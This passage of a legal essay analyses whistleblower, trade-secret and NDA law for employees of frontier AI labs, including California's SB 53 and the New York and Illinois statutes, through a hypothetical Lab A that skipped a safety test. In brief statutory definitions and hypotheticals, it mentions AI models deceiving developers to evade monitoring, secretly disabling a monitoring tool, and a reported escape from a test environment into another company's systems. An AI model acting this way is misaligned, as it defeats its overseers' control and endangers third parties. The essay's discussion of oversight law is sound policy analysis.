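- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
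- A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The transparency report makes it hard for Lab A to hide a skipped test lawfully. If the report leaves out the test, a careful reader may notice the gap. If it implies that the test took place, Lab A has made a misleading statement.

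Lab A could avoid the problem by changing its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Because of that delay, an engineer who sees Lab A skip a test may not know whether managers dropped the requirement the week before. She would still suspect a violation, which is enough for the federal immunity.

The duty to comply covers only the framework, so a promise in a speech or a private letter to Lab B doesn't become binding this way. However, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If Lab A uses that part to commit to an agreement with other labs, breaking the agreement also violates the framework.

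Only the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk still breaks the law, so the immunity should cover an employee who reports the lie.

### Which labs and which dangers the act covers

The act's definitions are narrow:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations.
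- A frontier developer has trained such a model or has started to train one.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
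- A critical safety incident can be actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury that results from losing control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training). It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

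The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Lab A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers on January 26, 2026, and of the two, only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. Other labs may have crossed the thresholds since then.

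Training one model above the computing threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the framework requirement applies to frontier models. If the untested model was trained with less computing than the threshold, Lab A could argue that the statute didn't require the test. The engineer's best reply would be that Lab A's published framework covered the smaller model anyway, and that Lab A made a false statement about complying with it.

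California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. For now, an employee may know better than the public whether her employer is covered.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the earlier version of its rules. The new text uses California's thresholds and requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. It applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

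Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of them. That list should help employees find out whether the law covers their employer. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by November 2026, when Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law.

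Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
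| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Mandatory yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Its own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The dates matter because a report must concern a suspected violation of law. Lab A can't violate the New York or Illinois act by skipping a test in December 2026. In 2027, it could violate New York's act, but not Illinois's framework requirement, by skipping a test it promised in its framework. The Illinois ban on false statements should apply sooner, because the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't give the ban a later start date. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's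 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's whistleblower rules also start in 2027.

Starting in 2028, the Illinois audits could expose a skipped test without an insider's help. The auditor must list material deviations from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

### Consumer-deception and securities law

Labs below the thresholds must still obey general laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission has used the act against companies that broke their published privacy promises, and a false claim about safety testing could be deceptive for the same reason. California and other states have similar laws.

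It may be hard to show that the claim mattered to customers. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may not care whether Lab A tested its model for biological-weapons risk. It would be easier to show for a company that chose Lab A because of its safety record.

Federal securities law prohibits materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including those of private companies. A lab that lies to a venture capital fund about its safety tests may therefore be breaking the law. The law becomes much easier to use once a lab sells shares to the public, because the lab must then publish regular reports on its business and risks, and many more investors rely on what it tells them.

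Employees also gain more protection after their company goes public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). The Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014).

An investor would have to show that the false claim was important, and courts often treat vague assurances such as "safety comes first" as puffery. A specific claim such as "We completed this test before release" is much easier to disprove. A broken promise is a weaker basis for a claim because a company can make a promise sincerely and change its mind later. Stronger evidence would be a statement Lab A made after skipping the test, claiming to have run it, or evidence that Lab A never intended to run it.

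### Keeping a job is different from avoiding a lawsuit

A whistleblower can have immunity from trade secret liability without having protection from retaliation, and vice versa. The immunity protects her if her employer sues her over a disclosure, and the retaliation protection helps her if the employer fires or otherwise punishes her for it.

SB 53's retaliation rules protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

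Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects them when they report a suspected legal violation to a government agency or to a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't protect them when they report a danger that isn't illegal.

The danger rule applies to more models than the act's other duties do. The whistleblower definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, refer to foundation models and set no minimum amount of training computation. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

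A covered employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can award attorney's fees if she wins. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation.

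The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53 greatly expands what employees can report, but it criticises several parts of the whistleblower rules. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee, which might include much of an information security department or only a few people who work on catastrophic risks. Contractors and outside evaluators generally get no protection from retaliation.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes a danger that might kill 49 people, one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents, and a cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out. The rules don't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and they don't guarantee confidentiality to whistleblowers who report to outside authorities. The institute also doubts that reports of danger will achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene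 if a lab hasn't broken a law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, goes further and argues that these limits will make the law almost unusable. She overstates the burden on whistleblowers when she says that they will have to show a foreseeable and material risk and that a good-faith belief won't be enough. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals such a danger, but doesn't have to prove that the danger exists. The institute calls this standard friendly to whistleblowers, and California already used it for reports of legal violations. Luskin's objection to the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is stronger, because an employee can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of risk might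 harm.

The California rules and the federal immunity protect different people and different reports. A contractor who reports a violation has the immunity but may lose her contract. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has retaliation protection, but the immunity doesn't cover any trade secrets she discloses. SB 53 stops a developer from enforcing a contract or policy that prevents her report, and a court might also treat a trade secret suit as retaliation. But a state law can't take away Lab A's right to sue under the DTSA.

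### The federal whistleblower bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a violation of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

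The recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company who can address the problem. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced a nearly identical proposal as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of reaching a vote. They also noted that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections.

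Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Unless the protections become law before the current Congress ends, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, though the bill's bipartisan support should help.

Congress is also considering broader regulation of AI labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one with binding safety standards, more safety breaches would violate federal law.

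In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed several amendments to the whistleblower bill. The most useful for the engineer would extend the bill's protection to reports of state AI law violations. As written, the bill wouldn't protect her for reporting that Lab A had violated SB 53 unless she could also point to a federal violation, a security lapse or a danger that Lab A had failed to address.

They would also delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". If the phrase stayed, a worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Other amendments would protect outside evaluators and allow fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation.

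None of these amendments would extend the trade secret immunity, and the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If a worker discloses a trade secret while reporting a danger that breaks no law, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful under the DTSA and that the bill therefore doesn't protect her from retaliation. She might reply that the bill defines an inadequate response to danger as an "AI violation", but that definition wouldn't make the response illegal. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the trade secret immunity covers every report the bill protects.

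None of these laws and bills lists competitors among its recipients. Gitau and colleagues come closest, proposing to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when danger is imminent. They have in mind warnings to the press, researchers or the general public. Lab B's managers could read such a warning, but the proposal doesn't clearly protect a private message to them.

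### Four versions of the Lab A breach

Suppose it is December 2026. Lab A is a large frontier developer in California, and its new model exceeds the computing threshold. The engineer helps run the lab's biological-weapons tests, so she is a covered employee. Her lawyer is ready to send logs containing trade secrets to the California attorney general, in confidence and solely to report what happened.

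In the first and easiest version, Lab A promises the test in its framework and states in its transparency report that the test took place. The engineer can report both a failure to follow the framework and a false statement, which could cost Lab A up to $2 million in penalties. If the people who wrote the report reasonably and honestly believed that the test had happened, only the failure to follow the framework is a violation. The immunity covers the logs, and California law would protect her from retaliation even if she worked in another department.

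In the second version, the model secretly disables a monitoring tool during ordinary internal use, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt, but Lab A must report the incident within 15 days. If it hasn't done so by day 16, the engineer can report a suspected violation. On day five, Lab A still has time to comply, so the immunity might not cover the logs yet, though she could report the danger as a covered employee if it is serious enough. Waiting for the deadline to pass would be safer for her but may leave other people at risk. In the meantime, she can show the logs to her lawyer to find out whether Lab A has already broken another law.

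In the third version, Lab A promised the test only in a private letter to Lab B. Lab A's framework doesn't mention the test, and Lab A has said nothing false in public. If the letter is a contract, Lab B may be able to sue, but a breach of contract isn't ordinarily a violation of law. The engineer's lawyer should check whether the framework incorporates the letter, or whether Lab A lied to Lab B to obtain something valuable, which might be fraud. If neither is true, the engineer shouldn't rely on the immunity. She could leave the logs behind and report only that Lab A skipped the test, since that fact probably isn't a trade secret. SB 53 would protect her job only if the missing test pointed to a serious enough danger.

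The fourth version involves a danger that no law covers. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose the engineer sees that Lab A's model could do something similar, but it has not done so, and Lab A has not broken any promise or made any false statement. SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic. A colleague who isn't a covered employee gets no protection from either California law. Grassley's bill could protect both of them if the danger is substantial and specific and Lab A fails to respond appropriately, but neither would have immunity for disclosing trade secrets. They could warn an official about a possible escape without handing over the code that shows how it could happen.

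## Nondisclosure agreements and other duties the immunity does not lift

An engineer who leaves the logs behind and reports only that Lab A skipped a test has probably disclosed no trade secret, but she may still have broken a contract. Technology companies usually make employees sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids disclosing confidential information whether or not it is a trade secret. The immunity doesn't release her from the NDA, because it removes liability only "under any Federal or State trade secret law".

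Companies seldom rely on trade secret law alone. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, a company called Digital sued a departing employee in October 2024 after finding evidence that he had taken documents and then learning that a competitor had hired him. It sued for misappropriation, breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty, conversion and computer fraud. If Lab A brought the same five claims against the engineer for a confidential report to an official, the immunity would defeat only the misappropriation claim.

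A company can also sue a whistleblower without invoking trade secret law. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators and later sued the bank for retaliation. In *Erhart v BofI* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2017), the bank's countersuit contained eight claims, none under a trade secret statute. Congress had not yet created the immunity when BofI sued in 2015, but the immunity would not have affected these claims.

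The Uniform Trade Secrets Act displaces other civil claims that merely restate a trade secret claim, so a court may dismiss a conversion claim that concerns only the secret. Courts disagree about whether the Act also displaces claims over confidential information that isn't a trade secret. The Act expressly preserves contract claims, which makes the NDA the employer's most dependable basis for a suit.

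### What an employer has to prove

To win a claim for breach of an NDA in California, an employer must prove that there was a contract, that the employer kept its own side (or had an excuse), that the employee broke the contract, and that the employer was harmed as a result. Erhart had promised not to "use, publish or disclose" BofI's trade secrets or confidential information "in any manner whatsoever", and to return all files when he left. Under terms like these, an employee can break the agreement just by keeping a copy at home.

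Lab A would have to prove damage, which may limit what it could recover. If the engineer tells only the state attorney general about the missing test, no competitor gains anything, and a court is unlikely to make her reimburse Lab A for a fine it incurred by breaking the law. Lab A could still ask a court to order her to return its files, and some NDAs require the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

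Hrdy and Seaman (2024) want courts to stop automatically enforcing confidentiality agreements that cover more than trade secrets. Courts would instead ask whether the information is legitimately secret, whether it is still secret, and whether the agreement works like a ban on joining a competitor. Hrdy and Seaman are mainly concerned with workers who want to change jobs. They also recommend that the agreements exclude disclosures required by law, but that exclusion wouldn't cover an engineer who volunteers information.

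The duty of loyalty forbids an employee from acting against her employer's interests while she works for it. The employer must show that she owed the duty and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Senior employees may owe a stricter fiduciary duty. The usual defendant is someone who helps a competitor before leaving. Chicago IP Litigation's *Suspicious downloads personal email forwarding and lies to investigators* (2026) describes a suit by Sagent, a drug company, against three people headed to a new competitor. The court let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and breach of contract continue against one of them.

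An employer has a weak claim for breach of loyalty against an employee who reports a crime. According to the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a summary of the common law, an agent (here, the employee) may reveal confidential information to protect someone else's superior interest, and has no duty to conceal that her principal (the employer) is committing a crime. The rule might also help an employee who warns of a danger that isn't illegal. But it limits only the duties that the law implies, so an employer with a signed NDA can sue for breach of that agreement instead.

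Conversion, the claim for taking someone else's property, fits a laptop or a box of original papers better than a copied file. A company whose file is copied still has the original, and courts differ on whether copying is enough. Even so, Unum used a conversion claim to get its documents back from Timothy Loftus before any court decided whether he had immunity.

Unauthorized access is the narrowest claim under federal law. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) includes *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, a decision from the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. An employee at home with COVID-19 had a colleague log in to her work computer and email her a spreadsheet of passwords. The court held that breaking an employer's computer-use policy without hacking doesn't violate the federal anti-hacking law. California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader because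 it forbids taking or copying data without permission and can apply to people who were entitled to log in.

Deleting data creates a separate risk. BofI accused Erhart of erasing hundreds of files from his work laptop and sued under the part of the federal computer law that covers damage to data. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let both the state and federal computer claims go to trial.

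### When public policy overrides an NDA

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy. California courts often use the test in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, under which a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Courts look for that policy in statutes, regulations and earlier decisions. They use this power to refuse enforcement cautiously, and one California court limited it to cases "free from doubt".

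*Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000) shows how the test works. A securities agent who had recommended unsuitable investments agreed to return her client's money only if the client kept quiet, even to regulators. The client later wrote to the agent's employer, which fired the agent. The industry's self-regulatory body then investigated and punished her. She sued the client for breach of contract and lost. Although the letter had gone to a private company, industry rules required that company to supervise the agent, and those rules carried out a federal statute.

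Bashant applied the same test to Erhart in 2017. She found four reasons to enforce his NDA: freedom of contract, the protection of trade secrets, the privacy of BofI's customers, and the bank's interest in keeping other business information confidential. She weighed these against the whistleblower laws, including section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. She then considered separately each thing Erhart had done with the information.

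She held that the NDA was unenforceable against his reports to the SEC and the bank's main regulator. But to justify taking the files, Erhart would have to show that he had reasonably needed them to support his allegations, and she left that question to a jury. The jury would also consider an email in which he sent his mother, for safekeeping, a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers. His whistleblower defences would not cover any leak to the press, but BofI had shown only that he and his lawyer communicated with a reporter.

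Bashant applied the same policy to the bank's tort claims. Courthouse News quotes the judge's reasoning that an employer can't "impose tort liability" on an employee for giving the government documents that whistleblower law allows him to provide. This reasoning can protect employees where the DTSA's immunity doesn't, because it applies to conversion and loyalty claims as well as contract claims. But it comes from a trial court, and it applies only if a whistleblower statute covers the employee's report.

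A unanimous jury rejected all six of BofI's remaining claims against Erhart, including the contract, conversion, loyalty and computer claims, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2023). The jury awarded him $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation, more than six years after BofI sued him.

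### The auditor who went to the New York Times

*UL v. Callington* (2025) tested the same defence for an employee who went to a newspaper. Joshua Callington audited factories for UL, which checks whether its customers' suppliers treat workers properly. He started as a contractor in 2017, became an employee in 2019 and conducted more than 120 audits. Both his contracts forbade him to disclose confidential information without written permission.

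The Spokesman-Review's *An $80 billion industry looks for child workers but keeps missing them* says that Callington, who had done more than 1,000 audits in a decade, had doubts about the business. Each audit had begun to feel like a struggle between wanting the truth and avoiding conflict. Auditors at several firms said their employers encouraged them to soften their findings.

According to Arnold & Porter, Callington contacted a *New York Times* journalist in September 2023 without UL's knowledge. That December, the newspaper named him as a source in an article about auditors who had failed to detect migrant child labor. UL investigated and found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to himself, some to personal storage accounts such as Dropbox. He had shared an unknown number with the newspaper through Dropbox and later deleted Dropbox from his laptop. UL fired him and sued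 him for misappropriation under federal and state law, breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and conversion.

Callington asked the court to strike the complaint under the anti-SLAPP law of Oregon, his home state. Such laws let defendants end meritless suits over public speech early. Judge Andrea Wood agreed that he had spoken in a public forum about a matter of public interest. But she did not accept that whistleblower laws gave him a public policy defence. Those laws protect disclosures to government authorities or in official proceedings, and other courts had declined to extend them to leaks to the press.

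Her ruling didn't decide whether Callington was liable. UL would still have to prove its claims, including that its documents contained trade secrets and that it suffered a loss. A company that sues over 76,000 documents has a much better case than one that sues over a single conversation, though the judge's reasoning didn't depend on the number of documents.

An older case, *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), supports this reasoning. As Keating and Green describe in *SOX Protection Does Not Extend to Media Leaks, Ninth Circuit Rules*, two Boeing auditors had given information to a newspaper. They argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them because press reports may eventually reach Congress or a regulator. The appeals court answered that the act protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, and that Congress could have added the media if it had wanted to.

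Neither case involved a disclosure to a competitor, but an employee who disclosed to one would probably do worse. No whistleblower statute discussed so far lists competitors as recipients. Callington could at least say that he had informed the public, but an engineer who privately emails Lab B can't. The recipient's interests matter too. Bashant noted in Erhart's favour that his mother couldn't benefit personally from the bank's information, whereas Lab B could benefit a great deal from Lab A's.

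The engineer's best argument would be that Lab A has little legitimate interest in hiding a skipped safety test. That might persuade a judge if the engineer told Lab B only that the test was skipped. But she would also need a public policy in favour of telling Lab B, and whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports to officials and supervisors. *Cariveau* is a possible analogy because the client there wrote to a private company, but Lab B has no legal duty to supervise Lab A.

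### Legal limits on what an NDA can forbid

Some rules limit NDAs before anyone sues. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to stop someone from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore punish a company for the wording of its contracts, even if the company never uses them against a whistleblower. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency has brought 34 enforcement actions over confidentiality and other terms that didn't explicitly allow reports to the SEC.

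The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over exit agreements that made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. An engineer could use it to report to the SEC that Lab A lied to investors about the biological-weapons test, but not to report the lie to Lab B.

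Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. That includes talking to one another, and sometimes to outsiders, about pay, hours and safety at work. An NDA can't lawfully take that right away. But the act excludes supervisors and independent contractors. A danger that a model poses to the public also isn't in itself a working condition. Under section 7, Lab A's testers could complain together that managers punish people who report failed tests, but a single tester who sent out the results would have much less protection.

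### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

NDAs became a public issue for AI labs in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreements also forbade them to reveal this promise. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salaries. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise.

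The following month, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets when they speak publicly, but asked labs not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

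The letter asked for more than the federal immunity gives, since the immunity doesn't cover public disclosure or a report made only to an independent organisation. But the signatories asked companies for promises, and a lab doesn't need Congress to act before it promises not to enforce its own NDA.

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements were the kind of contract that Rule 21F-17 forbids. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

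Exit agreements matter because employees may lose other protections when they leave. *New Jersey appellate court reinforces limitation on whistleblower claims* (Sheppard, 2025) describes Noah Bank's suit against a former employee who had signed an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The bank said she had kept and used confidential documents. The court held that New Jersey's whistleblower statute doesn't apply to what a person does after leaving the job.

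Labs have since put some assurances in writing. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, allows employees to report suspected violations of law to government agencies and gives them an anonymous hotline. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and that it would not keep the existence of such clauses secret. A promise not to punish criticism doesn't permit employees to disclose confidential files, and neither policy authorizes them to send such files to another lab.

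### Which documents to take

Courts that allow whistleblowers to take documents look for a connection between each document and the suspected violation. In *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), a federal court in California found that whistleblowers had done nothing wrongful by taking only documents relevant to the alleged fraud. Erhart said that every file he took related to a specific allegation, which helped him get to a jury. The Lab A engineer should be able to explain why she needs each page. She should also leave out users' personal data, because protecting their privacy gives Lab A a reason to enforce the NDA other than hiding misconduct.

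The amount taken matters for the same reason. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, tens of thousands of pages, after looking only at file names. In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that even a public policy exception wouldn't cover copying on that scale. Taking less doesn't guarantee protection. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia, applying California law, refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents. Daily Journal's *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take* notes that the amount taken didn't decide that case.

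An employee is in a stronger position if she took the documents from somewhere she was allowed to look. Erhart said he had properly accessed all his documents while doing his job. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), an employee who suspected age discrimination searched his supervisor's desk at night, copied a list of planned layoffs and showed it to a colleague who was on it. The appeals court called this a serious breach of trust and held that discrimination law didn't protect it. The engineer is safer if she uses the logs she opens for her work and stays out of her manager's folders, even if the best evidence is there.

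Where she keeps the copies can matter almost as much. In *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016), an appeals court upheld a decision in favour of an employee who had forwarded documents to a home email account she shared with her husband. She had sent only relevant documents, and she reasonably feared that colleagues might shred them. Giving copies to a lawyer is safer, but it still carries risk. In *Zahodnick v. IBM* (1997), the same appeals court ruled against a former employee who had kept confidential documents and sent them to his own lawyer. The DTSA would now protect such a disclosure from a trade secret claim, but not necessarily from a contract claim, unless the NDA itself includes the immunity, as Michael Pircio's did.

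The safest course may be to copy nothing. The engineer could tell the attorney general which logs exist, who keeps them and which dates to look at, and let the state demand them. Lab A would then have little to sue over except the conversation. But an agency with thousands of tips may ignore one that arrives without evidence, and Lab A might destroy the logs before anyone asks for them. Bashant gave both reasons for letting whistleblowers take some documents. If the engineer has good grounds to fear destruction, she should write down those grounds at the time, then give her lawyer a small set of relevant copies and keep none herself. She should not delete anything from her work laptop, even to hide what she did, because that could give Lab A a new claim and make an honest report look like theft.

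## What happens when an insider tells a rival firm

An engineer at Lab A may still prefer to write to someone she knows at Lab B. Lab A made its promise to Lab B, Lab B's researchers would understand the logs at once, and she may expect Lab B to act faster than a state agency with thousands of tips. But her message would fall outside the federal immunity and could make Lab B a defendant, even if nobody there asked for the message.

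### When a recipient becomes liable

Lab B is liable for acquiring a trade secret if it "knows or has reason to know" that someone used improper means to get it. It is also liable for using or disclosing a secret if it knows or has reason to know that the secret came from someone with a duty of secrecy, such as the engineer.

A recipient has reason to know something if a reasonable person with the same information would have worked it out. Lab B makes its own staff sign confidentiality agreements, so it could hardly persuade a judge that it thought Lab A's staff were free to share files.

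Lab B has a better argument if all it did was receive the message. The engineer learned everything lawfully through her job, and if she sends it unasked, Lab B hasn't stolen anything or bribed anyone. Lab A would answer that improper means include breaching a duty of secrecy, and that the secret reached Lab B only through such a breach. Lab A's reading is stronger once somebody at Lab B knowingly opens the file. An unopened email is weak evidence against Lab B. Parker Poe (2022), a law firm that represented LendSure in a Georgia case, expects the ruling to protect businesses from suits "based simply on email traffic".

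A recipient can also become liable after it starts using a secret. If a consultant takes Lab A's training method and sells it to Lab B as his own work, Lab B isn't liable for using it while it has no reason to suspect him. But if Lab A's lawyers then write to explain where the method came from, Lab B is liable for using it after that. Lab B would find it harder to plead ignorance of what its own staff knew or did, because courts often attribute employees' knowledge and actions at work to the company.

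### What each piece of information exposes

The fact that Lab A never ran the biological-weapons test is the safest of the engineer's three pieces of information to share. It probably isn't a trade secret, so a misappropriation claim against her or Lab B would be weak. She would still break a typical NDA by sharing it, and Lab A could fire her. California's whistleblower laws, SB 53 and section 1102.5, don't protect reports to a competitor. Lab A might also find it easier to prove damage than if she had told a regulator. For example, Lab B could repeat the story to a customer, who might then cancel a contract with Lab A.

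If the engineer tells Lab B only the bare fact, Lab B's main risk is a claim that it induced her to break her contract. Lab A would have to show that Lab B knew about the contract and did something intended to cause the breach. Reading one unsolicited sentence doesn't cause a breach, but a natural reply such as "Can you show me?" might. If the engineer answered by sending the logs, Lab A could argue that Lab B had induced her to breach a duty of secrecy, which the DTSA lists among improper means.

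Both the engineer and Lab B could face a trade secret claim over the logs. The reasoning that protected Michael Pircio wouldn't protect the engineer, because the statute doesn't immunize a disclosure to Lab B. Lab B might find it hard to prove that it hadn't used the logs, because a safety team that has read about a competitor's failed attempts can avoid repeating them without leaving any trace in its code.

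Lab B might want to pass the logs to the California attorney general. If its head of safety did so and met the usual conditions, she could claim the immunity for that disclosure, but this wouldn't excuse Lab B for acquiring or using the logs.

Disclosing the training method is the most dangerous for everyone involved. Based on the earlier figures, the engineer could owe Lab A up to $120 million, and Lab B could owe Lab A up to $150 million. Criminal liability also becomes more plausible, and it could extend beyond the engineer because section 1832 covers anyone who knowingly receives a stolen secret with the required intent.

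The leak could harm Lab B even if it never used the method. Its researchers may already be working on something similar, and independent discovery is lawful. But once one of them has opened Lab A's file, Lab B may have to convince a judge that the team's later progress did not come from the file.

### What the engineer may lawfully say

The engineer can tell Lab B what Lab A has already published. If Lab A promised a biological-weapons test in its framework but gave no result in its transparency report, she can point to both documents. NDAs usually exclude public information, and Lab B could have noticed the gap itself. But if her friend at Lab B asks whether Lab A really skipped the test, saying yes would disclose information that isn't public.

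She can also state some conclusions without revealing a trade secret. Saying "I wouldn't rely on Lab A's safety claims" gives Lab B nothing it could build, although a broad NDA or a promise not to criticise Lab A might still forbid it. The risk grows as she explains her conclusion. If she says that Lab A skipped the test because its new training method makes the model's refusals unreliable, she has revealed something about the method.

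If she later takes a job at Lab B, she can use her general skills there, including her knowledge of how to design a good safety test, but she can't type out Lab A's prompts from memory, because courts generally treat a memorised secret like a copied one.

Finally, she can pass on whatever Lab A has agreed to share, because a disclosure with the owner's "express or implied consent" isn't misappropriation. If Lab A promises in its letter to Lab B to send the test results, an employee whose job is to send them may do so. A promise only to run the test is much harder to read as permission for any employee to report that the test didn't happen. Labs could settle this by agreeing beforehand what outsiders may learn. Without such an agreement, only someone with authority to speak for Lab A can consent, and the engineer probably doesn't have that authority.

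Lab B holds the letter, so it has the simpler option of writing to Lab A, without involving an insider, to ask whether the test took place. Lab A might refuse to answer, but a false answer could amount to fraud if Lab B relied on it and lost money.

### Whether Lab B's lawyer is "an attorney"

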